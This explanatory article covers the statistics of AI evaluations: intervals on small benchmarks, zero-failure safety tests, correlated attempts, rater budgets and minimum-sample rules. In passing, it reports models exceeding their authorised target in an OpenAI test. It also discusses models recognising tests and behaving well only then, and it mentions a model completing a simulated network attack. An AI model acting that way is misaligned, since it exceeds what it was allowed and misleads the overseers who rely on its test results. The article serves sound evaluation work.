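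Bowyer and colleagues also simulated items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. For such tests, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlations within each group. On small sets, neither this nor the plain formula gave the stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model of the grouping did so at every size. It lets each group's pass rate vary around the overall rate and estimates the amount of variation from the data. But the simulated groups' pass rates varied exactly as the model assumes, so its coverage could be worse on real benchmarks.

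Comparisons between two models had similar problems. Replacing 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution, a common remedy for small samples, improved coverage. But on the smallest sets, the intervals for the difference between the models were more than 100 points wide, too wide to be useful.

Whether a difference counts as significant can depend on the method. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on two parts of an earlier version of Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems to which OpenAI had access and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Epoch AI did not consider the difference significant. Fisher's exact test supports this, since a gap at least this extreme would arise about 7% of the time if the true rates were equal. But the usual formula gives an interval for the gap of 3 to 57 points, and the Bayesian method gives about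 2 to 53, both of which exclude zero. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples, and here 48 problems seem too few to tell whether the true rates differ. The gap gives no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the score, because the model did worse on the problems OpenAI could see.

### Where the two positions agree

Miller defends the normal approximation for any test with "a large number of questions", and Anthropic, where he works, recommends it first in its summary. He doesn't define "large", but in one example he applies the formula to HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items. At a score of about 84%, the normal approximation gives an interval of 77.9% to 89.2% and Wilson's method gives 77.1% to 88.4%, so the choice makes little difference there.

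Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works for thousands of items, and they deliberately avoid naming a minimum number below which it fails. Like Miller, they see little reason to bootstrap a simple average. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary, while Bowyer and colleagues object that its coverage is poor.

Researchers still disagree about which method evaluators should use by default. Bowyer and colleagues have the better case, because Wilson's interval performs no worse on large sets and takes one line of code. Even their slowest Bayesian calculation took 200 milliseconds. The choice is also becoming more pressing, since expert-written tests tend to be small. Bowyer and colleagues mention a competition-mathematics test with 15 problems and a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions.

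### What zero failures rule out

A safety test with no failures is the extreme case, and the exact calculation for it is short. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An evaluator who wants to exclude a failure rate of 1% needs n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which rounds up to 299 trials without a failure.

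| Trials, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

A clean result on 20 items is compatible with a model that fails one time in eight. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would more likely than not pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench.

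The number of clean trials needed depends on the claim. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Five clean independent runs would be enough to show that Astra's rate is below 48%, because a model with a 48% rate would pass all five only 4% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, it would take 299 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

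### When a clean result is strong evidence

The upper limit shows how high the failure rate could still be. Kaur, whose audit found most safety suites too small to compare two models, also calculated how far a clean result should shift belief between two specific hypotheses. Under the first, the model is risky and fails at rate p. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a clean result on n independent prompts, the ratio is

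Λ₀ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ,

and for exactly one failure it is

Λ₁ = 2 [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ⁻¹.

With 520 prompts, the two results shift the odds as follows.

| Failure rate if the model is risky | Clean result | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 for acceptable | 7 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for acceptable | 1.5 to 1 for risky |
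| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable | 1.9 to 1 for risky |

If the failure is common in risky models, a clean result is strong evidence that a model is not risky, because a risky model would probably have failed at least once. If the failure is rare, risky and safe models will both probably pass, so a clean result provides almost no evidence, and a single observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. The two results are equally strong evidence when p, a risky model's failure rate per prompt, is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that rate is 0.13%.

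Kaur concludes that above this rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison can mislead. At 1%, both results favour the acceptable model, because even one failure is fewer than either kind of model would produce on average. It takes four failures to favour the risky hypothesis. Only the range of p between 0.13% and 0.27% meets both conditions: a single failure favours the risky hypothesis, and a clean result is stronger evidence than that failure. Kaur mentions that the evidence from a single failure changes direction, but not in the abstract, where the claim is most prominent.

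Kaur's more important argument concerns rare harms. To halve the odds that a model is risky, a clean test needs about 1.39/p prompts, where p is the rate of the harm. This is 138 prompts for a rate of 1%, but 13,862 for 0.01% and 138,629 for 0.001%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that a laboratory could feasibly run, which is too few to halve the odds for rates below about 1 in 72,000. That ceiling is an assumption about budgets, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is so rare. But because the number of prompts needed rises in inverse proportion to the rate, a larger budget would lower the minimum rate without removing it.

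Stricter standards require more prompts. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts if the failure rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

A better attack method can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine, as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate. To measure the success rate against risky models, evaluators need to try the method on a model known to have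 the dangerous capability, and Kaur says laboratories seldom publish the result.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a security company, APIsec. Readers can check the formulas with a calculator, so the source matters mainly for the assumed harm rates and the feasibility ceiling.

### Whether the trials are independent

These figures depend on the trials being independent, and safety prompts often aren't, because many are written from the same templates. Suppose 300 prompts come from 30 templates, ten from each, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice for grouped results, a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 prompts about 12% of the time, instead of 5% if the prompts were independent. Ruling out that failure rate would require about 430 prompts instead of 299. If prompts from the same template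 always passed or failed together, ruling it out would require 299 templates.

Repeated answers raise the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact confidence interval for that share is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, and on one of the four prompts about half the answers were bad. Nobody can calculate the rate of harmful answers users would face without knowing how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Similarly, if a red-teamer sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

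Independence would fail most seriously if a model recognized that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason. Every clean answer would then have the same cause, and 10,000 of them might provide little more evidence than a few. Kaur acknowledges the problem and argues that it strengthens the case against certifying rare harms with clean results. The problem also weakens the paper's more encouraging claim, that 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold at a rate of 1%, because that claim assumes independence too.

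A clean result, like Astra's mathematics score, applies to a particular population of items. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of attack prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real requests. The benchmarks were designed to imitate attackers, so this shows only that they differ from ordinary use. Still, applying an upper limit of 0.57% on AdvBench to any other kind of request requires further argument.

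### Showing that a failure can happen

Evaluators need only one verified case to show that a model can fail in some way, but to claim how often it fails they need a sample, with the number of failures, the number of trials and a description of how they chose the trials. A developer who finds one real failure in 20 runs therefore has good reason to report it, even if the test is too small to publish a rate from.

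Kaur's calculation supports the distinction. Suppose the question is whether a model can produce a certain harmful output under any method of attack, and the test has a 1% chance of falsely reporting such an output. A reproduced failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 100. A clean result on ordinary prompts hardly changes those odds, because even a capable model would rarely produce the output in response to them.

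If an automatic scorer wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a run of 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten apparent failures. Somebody therefore has to read the flagged answers and reproduce the behaviour to verify the claim.

The same distinction applies to successes. In September 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4. One verified solution proves that Astra can solve that problem, but it does not raise the earlier 97.6% to 100%. That score estimates how often the model succeeds under the test's own rules, and a model that fails a problem at first may solve it if people keep trying.

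## Why repeated attempts and variants do not count as distinct items

The standard errors described so far depend on the number of independent observations. Repeated attempts at one item are not independent, because an item that a model fails on the first attempt is probably also hard for it on the tenth. Items that share a template or a passage are not independent either. An evaluator who counts them all as independent will report a confidence interval that is too narrow, sometimes by a factor of five or more.

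### Intraclass correlation and design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the observations in a group are. The group may be the attempts on one item or the items from one source. ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

If a model always passes some items and always fails the others, ρ for its attempts is 1, and a second attempt at an item adds no information. If it has the same chance of passing every item, ρ is 0, and another attempt is as informative as a new item.

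The design effect is the variance of an average divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent observations. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys in 1965. For groups of m observations,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Each observation has a correlation of ρ with the m − 1 others in its group and none with the rest, which adds (m − 1)ρ to the variance. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally precise. For n groups of m observations it is

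effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

which approaches n/ρ as m grows. With a ρ of 1/3, for example, 20 items can never be worth more than 60 independent answers.

For groups of unequal size, the same paper suggests using the average size for m. That works when the sizes are similar but otherwise underestimates the variance. Suppose half the passages in a reading test have one question each and half have 19. The simple average is 10, but the variance depends on the average weighted by each passage's number of questions, and that average is 18.1. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.7, not the 1.9 calculated from the simple average.

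### A budget of 1,000 answers

In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulties, the variance is 1/12 between items and 1/6 between answers to the same item, so ρ is 1/3. An evaluator who can collect 1,000 answers could allocate them in any of these ways.

| Design | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one attempt each | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
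| 100 items, ten attempts each | 4 | 250 | 3.2 points |
| 20 items, fifty attempts each | 17.3 | 58 | 6.6 points |

Software that pooled all the answers would report a standard error of 1.6 points for every design. With 20 items, the resulting 95% interval would extend 3.1 points either side of the score and contain the model's generalized accuracy only about 36% of the time. Miller warns against this pooling. The remedy is to average the attempts on each item, then calculate the standard error from the 20 averages.

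The extra attempts are useful if the evaluator wants to measure only benchmark accuracy. Fifty attempts per item give that estimate a standard error of 1.3 points.

### How alike attempts on one item are

Miller assumed the spread of difficulties, but Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They gave models up to 64 attempts per question on two tests: GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Across GAIA's three levels, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. For eight model set-ups on FRAMES, it was between 0.50 and 0.74. Most of these values are well above 1/3, so repeated attempts usually added less information than in the 1,000-answer example.

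GPT-5 made 1,664 attempts on the 26 hardest GAIA questions. Because attempts on the same question were correlated (ρ = 0.63), they provided about as much information as 41 independent attempts. The model scored 44.2%, and Mustahsan and colleagues report a 95% interval from 28% to 60%, which correctly reflects the small number of questions. But they also recommend a formula that treats every attempt as independent, which would give an interval from 42% to 47%.

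A high ρ shows that a model behaves consistently on each question, which is useful to know before deploying it, but it does not make the average score more precise. On 50 FRAMES questions, with web search for both models, GPT-5 had a lower ρ than GPT-4o (0.50 against 0.74) but a narrower interval (17 points against 24). Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high ρ as a sign of reliability and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if ρ also rises, but whether a gain is real depends on the standard error of the gap.

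At temperature zero, ρ can come close to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, ran each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times, with nearly identical results. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). The researchers therefore reduced each scenario to a single proportion, and they acknowledge that 225 scenarios give limited power to detect small differences.

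### Items that share a source

Different questions about one passage can also rise and fall together. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this without requiring a separate estimate of ρ. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each item's score, adds up the results within each source, squares each total, and combines the squares:

SE(clustered) = √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (s_ic − s̄) )² ) / n,

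where s_ic is the score on item i from source c, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of items.

Suppose model A's 20 items, of which it passed 14, came from ten passages with two questions each, and A passed both questions on seven passages and failed both on three. Subtracting the mean score of 0.7 from each item's score and adding the results within each passage gives 0.6 for each of the seven passages and −1.4 for each of the three. The squares of these ten totals add up to 8.4, so the standard error is √8.4 / 20, or 14.5 points. The ordinary formula gives 10 points because it treats the two questions about each passage as independent.

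Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. Squaring the ratio between them gives the design effect, which can be used to calculate the effective sample size.

| Test | Items | Sources | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
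| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, but grouping questions by passage greatly reduces the precision of DROP scores and hardly affects RACE-H scores. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and those questions are less alike than DROP's. Evaluators therefore need to calculate the effect separately for each test. To compare two models, they can apply the same formula to the score differences.

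Automatically generated test questions can be very highly correlated. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers. They estimate an effective sample size of about 130, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule. At a score of 74%, close to the leading model's, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±1 point with 6,690 independent questions, but it is ±7.6 points with 130. The top three models scored within one point of each other, and statistical tests that accounted for the shared rules found no significant difference between them.

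### One hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much grouping increases the spread of scores. It used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates that each yield many variants. Qiu ran a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, 64 times on each of 20 variants from each of 250 templates, then used the stored answers to simulate thousands of evaluations. Each simulated evaluation had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty, but the number of templates they came from varied.

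| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, one variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, two variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, five variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, ten variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval does not account for templates, so it was about 13.5 points wide in every design. With ten templates, it excluded the true score about half the time.

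Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance between problems (ρ = 0.74). Ten variants per template therefore give a design effect of 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates are equivalent to about 13 from separate templates. The formula predicts a standard deviation √7.7, or 2.8, times as large as with 100 templates. In the data Qiu held out to check the prediction, it was 3.5 times as large.

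The difference arises because the pool of templates is finite. The 100-template design used much of the pool, including 30 of the 40 templates at one level of difficulty, so random selection caused less variation. Qiu corrected for this by multiplying the variance between sources by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources drawn and T the number available. This gave a predicted ratio of 3.49, close to the measured 3.52. The correction is appropriate because Qiu was estimating the score on the whole pool. An evaluator estimating performance on templates that haven't been written yet should use the uncorrected formula.

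Qiu made these predictions from a pilot on 15 original questions and kept those questions' templates out of the data used for checking, because shared sources can leak information between the two. The match is the median result over 20 such splits. Predictions from single pilots were off by between −13% and +16%, and those from pilots with only six questions were off by up to 38%.

An evaluator can use such predictions to choose a design. Suppose a team wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 problems. The predictions for the four designs are 2.6, 3.9, 6.4 and 9.1 points, so the team needs about 50 templates. With only 20 templates, doubling the variants per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. The pilot took 2,560 answers, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation (100 problems with 16 attempts each), so it is worth running only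 if the team uses the estimate repeatedly.

The mathematics results come from one small model, and Qiu cautions that ρ may differ for others. They also concern a single model's score rather than comparisons between models. Qiu warns that gaps of 10 points or more between candidates can be noise on ten templates. This is most plausible when the candidates get different templates, because comparing them on the same ten would cancel much of the noise.

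### Planning from earlier results, and when corrections fail

Public results from earlier models can serve as a pilot. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu randomly chose ten of 129 submissions to the benchmark and used them to predict the spread of scores for the other 119. For 40 tasks drawn from two, four or eight repositories, the predicted increase in spread was within 3% of the median increase in the other submissions. Using three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as using ten.

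The repositories accounted for only about 4% of the variance, but even a small ρ matters when groups are large. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks, so the sample was only about as precise as 26 random tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories did slightly better than random selection, because no single repository could dominate the sample by chance. These figures are for a typical submission, and some submissions differed considerably. Drawing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, and widening the interval does not remove this bias.

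Many evaluators correct for grouping afterwards by calculating clustered standard errors or resampling whole sources. Both methods have to estimate the variation between sources from the sources in the sample, so they fail when there are only a few. In Qiu's SWE-bench simulations, resampled intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. If all 40 tasks come from one repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has zero width. The clustered formula also gives a standard error of zero, because the deviations from the average sum to zero.

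Qiu instead widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, taking ρ from data outside the evaluation. For designs with few sources, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. When the score was the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

A high ρ does not prove that shared sources are the problem. Qiu grouped the MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. The scores varied because each simulated evaluation contained a different mix of subjects and difficulty levels. When the mix was fixed, the ordinary interval contained the true score 99% of the time.

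### Ten attempts at one simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of its most realistic tests on very few items. One item, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

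The completion rate doubled, but ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer one is better at this task. The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.37, so a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time if the versions were equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a test with ten attempts per version would detect the difference about one time in eight. To detect it 80% of the time, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per version, with each attempt using up to 100 million tokens.

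The newer version also finished AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier version had never finished it. AISI did not say how many attempts the earlier version made at it. If it made ten, an exact test combining the two networks gives p ≈ 0.07, which is suggestive evidence of improvement.

Counting steps instead of completions gives more information, but less than the number of steps implies. The April version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Its ten attempts are not 320 independent observations, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

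Ten attempts on one network reveal very little about other networks. With only one item, the evaluator cannot estimate how much difficulty varies between items. If networks varied as much as the items in Miller's example, ten attempts on one would estimate the average completion rate across networks with a standard error of 32 points, and unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 29. The April results illustrate the problem, since the same version finished one network three times and never finished the other. (AISI adds that it got stuck on ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so even that failure may say little about its skill with industrial control systems.)

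The three completions still prove that the model can carry out a long attack on a small, undefended network. Two networks are too few for AISI to estimate time horizons (the length of task that models can complete with a given reliability), so it uses a larger set of shorter tasks and calculates the uncertainty by resampling both the tasks and the runs on each task. Even that set has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, but however many attempts it made, that result is compatible with it failing up to 39% of similar tasks.

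### When more attempts are the better purchase

Repeated attempts are the right observations for measuring how reliably a model does one particular task. A company that plans to use an agent for a single procedure needs many runs of that procedure and would learn little from other tasks. Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones also requires more attempts on that network.

For a score meant to apply more widely, new items are better as long as they cost no more than new attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues show this by fixing the total number of answers, B. With n items, the variance of the score is

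variance between items / n + variance within items / B.

Only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the budget, and it shrinks as the number of items grows. In their example, where the variance between items is five times the variance within them, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 items and four attempts each than with ten items and 40 attempts each. Extra attempts per item become worthwhile when no more items are available.

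Often, though, writing and checking a new item costs far more than running a model again. A standard result from survey sampling then gives the best number of attempts per item:

K = √( (cost of a new item / cost of an attempt) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

If a new item costs as much as 100 attempts, the best number of attempts per item is about 14 when ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same item, is 1/3, six when it is 0.74, and three when it is 0.9. Extra attempts are more useful when a model's answers to the same item vary widely. But later evaluations can reuse an item, so its cost should be spread over every model that will attempt it, which favours writing more items.

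Extra attempts help most when comparing similar models, because the score differences have a much lower ρ than the scores themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was about one sixth of that due to variation in the answers, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.03. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one attempt.

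Wang calculates that on the coding test HumanEval, two models scoring about 50% typically have to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one attempt per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many attempts as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's calculations treat the items as independent, so the remaining error could be larger on tests whose items share sources.

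### More items or more human raters

Evaluators face a similar choice when people provide the correct answers. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, is partly a matter of opinion, and a fixed budget can pay for many comments with one rater each or fewer comments with many raters. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human ratings and generated artificial ratings from it, along with answers from two AI models, one deliberately made worse. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to detect the difference between the two models.

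The best design depended mainly on the measure. Accuracy measures whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' majority answer. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers, so it distinguishes a comment that 55% of people find toxic from one that 95% find toxic.

| Ratings of | Smallest budget for accuracy | Smallest budget for total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
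| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive comments | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

A single rater is usually enough to measure accuracy because errors in individual labels average out over many items. Measuring total variation requires more raters, because one rating gives almost no information about how opinion divides on an item. With 100 raters, the standard error of the share who find a comment toxic is at most 5 percentage points.

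Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend more than ten where the range of opinion matters and say about 1,000 ratings can be enough. The advice to match the number of raters to the measure is sound, but 1,000 ratings would not have been enough for accuracy on two of the datasets in the table.

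The case for very large numbers of raters is weaker. With 120 raters per item, a thousand ratings cover only about eight comments, and in a dataset of job-related tweets the best design for total variation had 240 raters and roughly one tweet. Such designs do well in the simulation partly because Pandita and colleagues made the worse model worse by the same proportion on every item. A real model might misjudge sarcasm but handle insults well, and a test of eight comments could miss that. The number of answers from each AI model also rose with the number of raters, so the simulation doesn't isolate the benefit of extra raters. When designs were judged by the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best number of raters for total variation on these three datasets was only five to seven. Pandita and colleagues did not have the budget to test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

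## Minimum-sample rules for reporting a result

Evaluators often break scores down by subject, language or type of harm, and some of these categories contain only a few items. A minimum-sample rule sets how many items, sources or attempts a result needs before the evaluator reports it. The rule applies after the data is collected, unlike power analysis, which helps an evaluator decide how much data to collect.

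Small categories mislead most when readers compare many of them. Suppose a test has 11 categories of nine items each, and a model's true pass rate is 70% in every category. By chance alone, its best and worst categories will differ by about 47 percentage points on average, so its apparent weak spots will mostly be noise. With 97 items per category, the difference would be about 15 points.

The rule can take several forms. Suppose the model passes four of the nine items in one category.

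| Form of the rule | What the report shows |
|---|---|
| Withhold the figure | "Too few items (9)" |
| Flag the figure | 44%, with an interval from 19% to 73% and a warning about the sample size |
| Merge categories | 65% on 40 items, after adding a related category in which the model passed 22 of 31 |
| Report only a bound | "At most 73%" |

### Thresholds based on precision

The simplest way to derive a threshold is to decide how wide an interval is acceptable. If the 95% interval should extend no more than h to either side of the score, the usual formula for the standard error gives

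n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / h².

| Wanted precision | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 80% | Pass rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 items | 62 items | 35 items |
| ±5 points | 385 items | 246 items | 139 items |
| ±3 points | 1,068 items | 683 items | 385 items |

Evaluators rarely know the pass rate in advance, so the safe choice is the column for 50%, which requires the most items. At that pass rate, nine items give a precision of about ±33 percentage points, and 30 items give about ±18.

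A minimum sample size set for reporting one model's score can be too small for comparing two models. If two models attempt the same 97 items and disagree on 30% of them, the confidence interval for the gap between their scores is about ±11 points. An evaluator who wants to rank models should therefore base the minimum on the gap, using the disagreement rate.

The formula also assumes independent items, so the rule should set a minimum effective sample size or a minimum number of sources, such as problem templates. A minimum number of answers could be reached with a thousand attempts at nine items, and a minimum number of items with hundreds of near-duplicates. Qiu studied mathematics templates whose variants had a correlation of 0.74. With ten variants per template, a precision of ±10 points would take nearly 750 problems. Even with more variants per template, it would take at least 72 templates.

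### Thresholds based on how an estimate behaves

When no simple formula gives the required sample size, researchers look for the size at which the estimate stops changing. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured how strongly a verifier's errors on the same problem were correlated. A verifier is a program that marks a model's answers during training. Xin sampled eight answers from a small model to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.53 over all problems and hardly changed after the first 2,000.

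Estimates for particular kinds of answer were less stable. For answers that were large numbers, the correlation was 0.0 with 29 groups of eight and 0.66 with 243. Xin therefore reported separate estimates only for kinds of answer with at least 100 groups, and recommends the same threshold for replications.

The example shows that 29 groups were too few, but not that 100 are enough, because the paper gives no estimates for this category between 29 and 243 groups. Xin acknowledges choosing the threshold after seeing the instability and says that setting it in advance would have been better. The paper also departs from its own rule by printing eight estimates for a second, larger model, although only six of those categories had reached 100 groups. It labels these results as preliminary but leaves the group counts out of the table.

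An estimate of exactly zero may also mean that the 29 groups contained few or no verifier errors. For rare events, precision depends mainly on how many events the sample contains. With k observed events, the relative standard error of the rate is about 1/√k, so ten events give a relative standard error of about 32%, whether they came from 100 items or 10,000. A minimum number of events would therefore be a better rule for rare events than a minimum number of items.

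A running score can also look more stable than it is, because each new estimate reuses nearly all the old data. At a pass rate of 50%, adding ten items to 100 typically moves the score by only 1.5 points, while its standard error is still about 5 points. Comparing estimates from separate subsets of the same size avoids this problem.

Researchers can also choose a minimum sample size by simulating the decision that the data will support. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace a human rater. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, swaps one for the model's rating, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. In simulations where the researchers knew which raters were more accurate, the test accepted 88% of the better models with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than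 5% of the worse models at every sample size they examined, so the extra items mainly reduced wrongful rejections of better models.

Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items often suffice, but their results on real data suggest that this is a little low as a minimum. For each model that passed with 300 items, they found the smallest number with which it would have passed. The median was 111, and one model needed 225. In their simulations, tasks with only two possible labels, or with few ratings per item, needed more items. Since every item needs at least three human ratings, 100 items means at least 300 ratings.

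### METR's limit of 16 hours

The research organisation METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR runs each model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's suite has 228 tasks, more than twice the 97 needed for a precision of ±10 points, but only five of them take 16 hours or longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. In May 2026, METR therefore reported only a lower bound for the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours".

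The sample size for such a claim is five, the number of long tasks. If a model completed three of them, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from 15% to 95%. Even if it completed all five on every attempt, the interval would run from 48% to 100%, which would not quite rule out a success rate below one half. To locate a horizon, METR also needs tasks on both sides of it, including some that the model usually fails. Without them, the crossing point depends on the assumed shape of the curve. That shape matters even within the suite's range, since a correction to METR's modelling assumptions in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

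The "16 hours" is the limit of the task suite, not the lower end of a confidence interval. Treating it as a guarantee would be overconfident, because the success rates behind it have their own errors.

METR could instead have published a figure with a very wide interval, which would have kept more information. But readers tend to repeat the middle value, and a forecast of AI progress based on it could be badly wrong. The bound avoids this, but it gives every model beyond the limit the same result, so the measure cannot rank the strongest models or show whether progress is speeding up.

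METR does not appear to have introduced a longer suite or a different reporting rule since May. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning that they were not robust, instead of reporting a bound. Longer tasks would solve the problem but take a lot of work to prepare. If METR wanted 97 tasks of at least 16 hours, timing one person on each would alone take over 1,550 hours of skilled work.

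### Rules based on noise instead of counts

A fixed minimum number of items doesn't account for how noisy the scores are. On the same 97 items, a model that passes half has a much wider confidence interval than one that passes 95%. An evaluator could instead report any result whose interval is narrow enough. This rule needs Wilson's interval, because the usual normal-approximation formula gives a perfect score on three items an interval of zero width, so that result would qualify.

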